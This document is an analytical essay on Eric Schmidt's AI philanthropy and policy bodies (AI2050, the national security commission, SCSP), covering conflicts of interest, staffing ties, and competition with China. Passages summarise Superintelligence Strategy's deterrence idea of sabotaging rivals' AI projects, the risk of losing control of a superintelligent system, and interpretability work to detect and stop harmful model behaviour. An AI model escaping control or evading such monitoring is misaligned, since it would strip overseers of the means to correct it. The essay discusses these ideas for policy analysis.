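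EconoTimes reported in *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) that the 19 recommendations are for government, industry, educators, labour and philanthropy to carry out, ideally within 12 to 24 months. Six concern education, including AI lessons in schools and a requirement that every graduate learn to use AI in their own discipline. Three concern access to AI, such as subsidised accounts for students and small businesses. One would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics combine data from companies, states and colleges to track hiring, wages and the use of AI.

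The most interesting idea is for the government to set thresholds for trouble in the labour market in advance, and to start or expand support for workers when the figures cross them. This avoids spending heavily on a crisis that may never come, and Congress would not have to start debating a response after people had lost their jobs. But it depends on the data, because a threshold based on unemployment could trigger support much too late if tasks change before employment does.

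Nvidia's involvement is a reason for some caution, because the company sells AI chips and would benefit from the wider use of AI that the proposals on access would encourage. The proposals could still be good, and the task force also recommended help for workers displaced by AI, which would do less to increase Nvidia's sales.

### Investments and disclosure

The conflict-of-interest complaint goes back to Schmidt's years on the commission. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. By another count, which PYMNTS summarised in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, his venture funds and others in which he had a stake had backed at least 57 AI companies. Neither number measures how much he stood to gain, since a small share in a fund that holds many companies may be worth little.

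Some of Schmidt's holdings were large or closely related to the commission's work. He still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock in 2022. He also invested in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military, and sat on its board. The company won a $1.5 million Air Force contract in 2021. Other commissioners had similar ties, including executives of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

EPIC objected that the public couldn't examine these interests. Schmidt had filed a 38-page financial disclosure, far longer than those of his fellow commissioners, but EPIC's records request produced none of it. The objection applies to federal rules at least as much as to Schmidt, since he did disclose his finances to the government and the rules generally keep such forms from part-time advisers confidential. That may be reasonable for an adviser who attends a few meetings, but it seems badly suited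 to the chair of a commission that was drafting laws for a whole industry.

A spokesperson for Schmidt told Northrop that his charitable work complied with "all applicable legal and ethical requirements", and complained that critics attack executives who volunteer their time. An SCSP spokesperson said that commissioners generally avoided discussing individual companies or contracts, and would recuse themselves if they saw a conflict. The spokesperson added that Congress and the executive branch, not advisers, decide what becomes policy. Northrop found no evidence that the government had given special treatment to any company Schmidt had invested in.

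That reply is fairly convincing about contracts, but less so about the commission's main advice, which was to spend far more on AI in general, because a commissioner can't recuse himself from the commission's whole subject. Such spending could raise the value of hundreds of companies at once, so Schmidt's investments could gain without anyone doing him a favour.

An earlier complaint came from Roma Laster, a Pentagon official who monitored conflicts of interest on the Defense Innovation Board. Laster alleged that Schmidt had asked a briefer which cloud provider a project used and, on hearing that it was Amazon, whether the team had considered another. Laster worried that this was a hint in favour of Google, though it could also have been an ordinary question from someone who knew the industry. ProPublica published the account, and Schmidt declined to comment on it.

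*Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, a report by the Tech Transparency Project, raises a different problem. It lists among his ties to that industry a $17 million investment that his private foundation made in 2019, while he was warning about Chinese AI. If he had a stake in Chinese AI, tougher policy on China might have cost him money, which makes it less likely that he exaggerated the threat for profit. The investment also strengthens the case for publishing the disclosures, because readers of his advice could not tell whether he stood to gain or lose from it.

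### Staff in the White House science office

In March 2022 Politico reported on Schmidt's links to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. According to Northrop's account of the article, more than a dozen of the office's employees had some past association with Schmidt, and Schmidt Futures was indirectly paying the salaries of two. Winters adds that one of the two later became the office's chief of staff, and that the office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Two more officials worked part-time at the Broad Institute, a biology research centre whose board Schmidt chaired.

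Schmidt Futures denied any impropriety. It said that 20 organisations had pooled money to pay for staff at a "chronically underfunded" office. If so, Schmidt was one of many donors, and the practice was not unusual for that office.

The payments and the jobs are documented, but it is an inference that they changed any decision on AI. A past association with Schmidt is weak evidence for it, since he funds many people in science policy. The salaries are more troubling, because an official whose pay comes partly from a donor has a reason not to annoy that donor, even if the donor never asks for anything. The lawyers' advice about the fellowship suggests that people inside the office also saw the risk.

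Schmidt has also placed people in government through the China Strategy Group. He assembled it in 2020, and it wrote a technology strategy for the incoming Biden administration. Two of its members, Elizabeth Economy and Jason Matheny, then joined the administration. Think tanks of all kinds place people in government this way, and it is much easier to defend than paying officials' salaries.

### Regulation and the race with China

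Critics also object to the advice itself. Winters noted that an SCSP blog post had attributed protective AI regulation to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling". In a 2022 Axios interview, Schmidt dismissed antitrust as a domestic issue and said the real task was to compete with China and win. A year later, he told the government to leave AI regulation to the large technology companies, according to *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government...* (Hetzner, 2023).

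Schmidt's advice on antitrust is the closest to his financial interests, because weaker enforcement would directly help Alphabet. Gary Rieschel, an investor who belonged to the China Strategy Group, told Northrop that Schmidt was "100 percent sincere" and acted out of patriotism. That may well be true, but a person can sincerely believe something that also benefits them financially, and disclosure rules exist partly because outsiders can't tell sincere advice from self-interested advice.

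Justin Sherman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued that if China's uses of AI are awful, it makes no sense to say the US is racing China, because people in a race are running to the same place. Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, answered that the competition is about values, and pointed out that two of the final report's 16 chapters deal with responsible and ethical use. That answer works if the US competes by building AI that protects privacy and rights, but less well when fear of losing becomes the reason to delay rules that would protect them.

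Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, disputed the facts, telling Northrop in 2022 that there was an incentive to exaggerate China's abilities, that the US had a lasting lead, and that AI would not have a huge effect on security or the economy within ten years. American companies still had the strongest models in late 2026, so Ding has been right about the lead so far. Ding's prediction about AI's effects looks much weaker, and the commission was closer to the truth there.

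## What do these efforts share in aims, people and framing, and where do they conflict?

The fellowships and the policy bodies want more research and more talented people working with AI, but they differ on who should benefit. AI2050 is meant to help society as a whole, whereas the commission worked for the United States and SCSP still does. Hardly anyone except Schmidt works on both the fellowships and the policy work. The main connection between them is Schmidt's thinking, which combines staying ahead of China with negotiating limits on AI.

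### Aims

| Effort | Stated aim | Main beneficiary | Time horizon | Audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI2050 | Solve the problems that stand between AI and a good outcome | Society everywhere | 2050 | Researchers |
| AI in Science fellowship | Speed up discovery by training scientists to use AI | Science | None stated beyond the six-year programme | Postdocs and universities |
| The commission | Meet US security and defence needs | United States | Mainly 2025, with some longer goals | Congress and the president |
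| SCSP | Strengthen US competitiveness | United States | 2030 | Officials, companies and the public |

All four efforts treat talent as scarce, but for different reasons. At AI2050's launch, Manyika hoped the list of hard problems would "crowd talent into the field". In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, published the same year, Schmidt (2022) treated talent as a source of national strength. He cited an index that scored the United States five times higher than China on AI talent, and concluded that the country must keep attracting the best people. On that view, the United States gains when a researcher moves from Bangalore to Boston, but the move shouldn't matter to AI2050, because it promises to support researchers "from across the globe".

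In practice AI2050's money goes mostly to the United States. Of the 99 fellows named up to 2025 on its *Fellows Community* page, about 70 are at American institutions. Ten are in Britain, eight in Canada, three each in Switzerland and India, two in Singapore, and one each in Germany and South Africa. None is at an institution in China. The nine universities in the AI in Science fellowship are all in the US, Britain, Canada or Singapore. Whatever the intention, both programmes mainly strengthen research in America and friendly countries, which is also what SCSP wants.

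The two sides sometimes support the same policy for different reasons. The commission recommended a National AI Research Resource, which would give computing power and data to researchers outside the big companies and elite universities. Hard problem 6, on access to AI, includes almost the same example. But Schmidt justifies the resource in his essay partly by its benefits for "overall national competitiveness", while Manyika's list focuses on people and countries that don't lead AI development.

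AI2050 funds economists to study AI's effect on work, and SCSP's task force has also made proposals about it. The task force wrote about Americans, while AI2050's hard problem 5 gives special attention to countries and communities that neither lead AI development nor use AI directly.

At AI2050's launch, Schmidt Futures listed SCSP among the Schmidts' efforts "to support AI research". That description was loose, because SCSP mainly produces policy advice. Its first report was about long-term US competitiveness, and Schmidt and Robert Work presented it to journalists at the Project for Media and National Security's *AI and National Security Report* (2022) event. The launch statement later describes SCSP's purpose correctly, so someone who read the whole paragraph would not mistake it for a research funder.

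SCSP may still support AI research indirectly, by persuading the government to pay for it. Schmidt told Fortune (2020) that government research funding "can't be made up by private philanthropy". He was clearly right about the scale, since AI2050's original pledge averages $25 million a year and the commission wanted Congress to spend more than a thousand times that on non-defence AI research in 2026.

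### People

Schmidt funds AI2050 and, according to City AM's *Former Google boss launches $125m philanthropic fund to tackle AI issues*, was also to make its funding decisions with Manyika. So the person who chairs the main advocate of American leadership in AI also helps choose who studies how to make AI beneficial.

Manyika has also advised governments, but through other bodies. *Commissioner — James Manyika*, a biography from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says he was vice chair of a national committee that advised the US government on AI and co-led the UN Secretary-General's AI panel. The UN post is much closer to the cooperative side of AI2050's agenda than anything SCSP does. He had advised Schmidt Futures without pay since 2019, but he was not a member of the commission, and SCSP's team page doesn't list him.

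His main job is at Google, where he is president for research, labs, technology and society. City AM reported that he co-chairs AI2050 in a personal capacity. Google therefore has no formal role in the programme, but one of the programme's two chairs is a senior executive at a company competing to build the most capable AI.

Henry Kissinger's work influenced both AI2050 and SCSP. According to AI2050's launch statement, the programme "stems in part from issues raised" in *The Age of AI* (2021), which he wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. SCSP is modelled on the project Kissinger led in the 1950s. Neither Kissinger, who died in 2023, nor Huttenlocher appears on AI2050's team page or among SCSP's advisers, so the link is more between ideas than organisations.

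The launch statement also credits an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika edited, which included Schmidt's essay on great power competition. In it, he draws on *The Age of AI* to argue that a country that depends on digital platforms based in a rival state gives that state leverage in a crisis, and that rivals should look for ways to limit dangerous military uses of AI. The thinking around AI2050 therefore included the case for American leadership from the beginning, along with a case for restraint.

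The staff lists have much less in common. AI2050 names seven people on its team, including both Schmidts and Manyika. Of the seven, only Eric Schmidt sat on the commission or appears on SCSP's page, and none of SCSP's four board members works for AI2050. By contrast, the commission and SCSP overlap even outside their staff, since four former commissioners (Mignon Clyburn, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths and Eric Horvitz) are on SCSP's list of current and former expert advisers.

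Only one of AI2050's first 99 fellows, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, is on that list. He studies AI and the economy, one of the subjects where the two organisations' interests are closest.

AI2050's executive director also has a background in national security. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Mark Greaves*, Greaves came from the National Security Directorate of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and ran large AI research programmes there for the US government. This makes AI2050 less purely academic than its list of fellows suggests, but it doesn't show that the programme coordinates with SCSP.

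The most direct link between the fellowship and Schmidt's strategic writing is Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He is a 2023 AI2050 fellow (some reports wrongly say 2025), and in March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. According to his AI2050 page, Hendrycks also advises Scale AI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

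Hendrycks received his AI2050 award for a project on hard problem 3, safety and control, according to AI2050's *Community Perspective*. The project involves looking inside a model for patterns that correspond to traits such as harmfulness, so that developers can adjust the model or stop it when those patterns appear. The award was not for work on geopolitics. It shows that Schmidt's philanthropy and his policy writing draw on some of the same people, but it doesn't make the strategy paper a product of AI2050.

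### Hard problem 8 and the aim of winning

AI2050's Problem 8 covers competition and cooperation between countries, companies and others with a stake in AI. Its examples include avoiding races that sacrifice safety, agreeing on treaties that each side can verify, and keeping the arrival of AGI stable. SCSP wants the United States to win the technology competition by 2030.

These goals conflict less than they seem to. Manyika titled this part of the list "Develop, deploy, use and compete for AI responsibly", so AI2050 accepts that countries will compete. A country could try to win without cutting back on safety.

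These aims conflict when safety takes time. Suppose an American company has a powerful new model that needs three more months of testing, and its closest Chinese competitor is six months behind. Someone whose goal is to win would see the tests as losing half the lead, while someone working on problem 8 would want an agreement that let both companies test without falling behind.

Racing to adopt AI may also be a poor way to gain a military advantage. CSET (2021), a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, argued that the usual view that the side adopting the most AI soonest wins can mislead American strategists. This view leaves out accidents and the new weaknesses that AI brings. A military that rushes unreliable systems into service could be worse off than one that waits.

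Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the clearest example of an AI2050 fellow working on problem 8. There may well be others, because the programme doesn't list its fellows by problem, and problem 8 also covers cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. But most fellows are computer scientists or use AI in another science, and relations between states are a small part of what AI2050 funds.

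Ding's project tries to explain why China has a very good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, even though many people expect authoritarian countries to handle dangerous technology badly. Ding told AI2050 that American regulators pointed to China as a model when they were helping India improve its aviation safety. If Ding can explain how China did this, it might help the US and China cooperate on AI safety.

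Part of the answer seems to be international industry associations. One airline's crash damages the reputation of every airline, so companies have a reason to help the weakest performers. Companies share safety data in private, because a poor performer that would never publish its figures may show them to its peers. Chinese aviation workers had also been afraid of punishment for reporting mistakes, so the authorities increased the punishment for failing to report them.

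It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. As Ding points out, the nuclear industry formed its worldwide association after Chernobyl, and AI had not had an accident on that scale. AI companies in the two countries also have less reason than airlines to trust each other with their data, because their governments treat AI as a strategic asset.

In 2022 Ding publicly disputed the view of China that Schmidt's circle promoted, and AI2050 made Ding a fellow in its next cohort. This suggests that AI2050 has some independence, since a programme that existed to support SCSP's argument would have been unlikely to choose Ding.

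### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is Schmidt's best-known attempt to reconcile competition with restraint. It starts from the claim that any country's rush to build superintelligence threatens all the others. The country could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain enough power to dominate its rivals.

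Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop the project. They could spoil a model's training with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. A government that expects this will see little point in bidding for dominance. The authors call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that sabotage is easy enough for MAIM to describe the world already.

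In July 2022, five months after launching AI2050, Schmidt called for a nuclear-style deterrence regime for AI, according to Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Thinks AI Is As Powerful As Nukes*, which quotes the technology site Motherboard.

Besides deterrence, *Superintelligence Strategy* calls on countries to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, protecting trained models from theft and making AI products refuse malicious requests. Its third part is competitiveness, which includes making chips at home, adopting AI-enabled weapons and easing immigration for AI scientists. Much of this third part resembles the commission's final report.

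The main objection to using this kind of deterrence for AI is that countries can't easily see what their rivals are doing. Schmidt made this point in his 2022 essay. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, but an AI system's abilities change, and people can copy it and run it on fairly small machines. A government that can't tell whether its rival is close to superintelligence might attack too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war.

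Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part by proposing that countries make their data centres more transparent, build them far from cities and state clearly how they would escalate. Training an advanced model also takes far more computing power than running one, so the largest projects are harder to hide than Schmidt's point about copying implies. But Hendrycks and colleagues call surveillance of rivals and agreement on thresholds "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. If those problems stay unsolved, the threat of sabotage could make a crisis more likely.

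The paper supports a strong economic and military position and keeping the Western world "at the forefront", but it warns against any attempt at a monopoly on power. SCSP's aim of winning is compatible with this if winning means faster growth and better technology. But an outsider may not be able to tell a large lead from a bid for dominance, and under MAIM the outsider decides whether to attack.

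### Schmidt on China in 2026

Schmidt's recent statements are more conciliatory than SCSP's mission statement. On 22 October 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that China was about six months behind the US in AI, down from one or two years not long before, and predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). The newspaper reported that he said the competition was not a zero-sum game and China was not an enemy, and that he urged dialogue and cooperation. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state and paraphrased him, so it may have made him sound friendlier than he was.

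Schmidt is more concerned about how China releases its AI. A video of him at an SCSP expo spread on Chinese social media in June 2026. He said in it that he and others in government had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy was beginning to fail, according to IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026). He said he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on open-source AI, because it put the technology largely beyond the control of the US or anyone else.

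That worry is in tension with AI2050's rule that fellows' work must be open-source and published. The two are consistent if the danger comes from powerful models that anyone can download, since most fellows release papers and research tools instead. Still, Chinese developers can use whatever the fellows publish. AI2050 should welcome this if it makes AI safer, but someone focused on preserving an American lead might not.

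### Do the efforts help or hinder each other?

Schmidt comes closest to arguing that these efforts complement each other. His foundation presented AI2050 and SCSP as parts of one series, and his view of research funding implies a division of labour in which philanthropists back unusual projects and governments pay for the rest. His essay suggests another connection, because he called for research on verifying limits on military AI, which he wrote was "difficult or impossible with present technology". Problem 8 covers that research, and SCSP has the contacts to bring the results to officials.

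This is a good argument for what the programmes could do together, but there is less evidence that they do it. Ding's project and the economists' work are useful to policymakers, but AI2050's research would reliably inform SCSP's advice only if the two organisations shared more than a chair and one adviser.

A more sceptical view, inferred here from the staff lists rather than taken from a critic, is that these efforts share a donor and little else. This is about right for the AI in Science fellowship, most of whose fellows work on subjects like rivers or porous materials. It fits AI2050 less well, because Schmidt helps run the programme and its founders drew on the same book and essays as his policy work.

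Critics of the AI race give reasons to think SCSP could undermine the cooperation AI2050 hopes for, although they criticize the race in general, not Schmidt's institutions. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) argues that the US and China should make AI safety a shared priority instead of racing for dominance. Hyams once ran the jobs site Indeed and sits on the board of a political group that supports AI guardrails. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* likewise warned that the race could take humanity "off a cliff".

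Ding told AI2050 that national security officials have strong incentives to outcompete rivals, and find it easier to imagine a conflict than an accident. An organisation that keeps telling those officials the margin for error is shrinking will probably reinforce this way of thinking. Cutting technology ties could also make it harder for companies to build the kind of private, trusting contacts that improved aviation safety.

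But rivals can still reach agreements. The commission wanted the US and China to commit to human control of nuclear weapons, and their presidents later did so while the technology contest continued. Schmidt also warned in his essay against cutting research ties that benefit both countries. The nuclear commitment was relatively easy, however, because neither country had to give up any AI capability it wanted. A treaty to slow frontier AI development would require much bigger concessions, and a government that had promised to win by 2030 would find it especially hard to sign.
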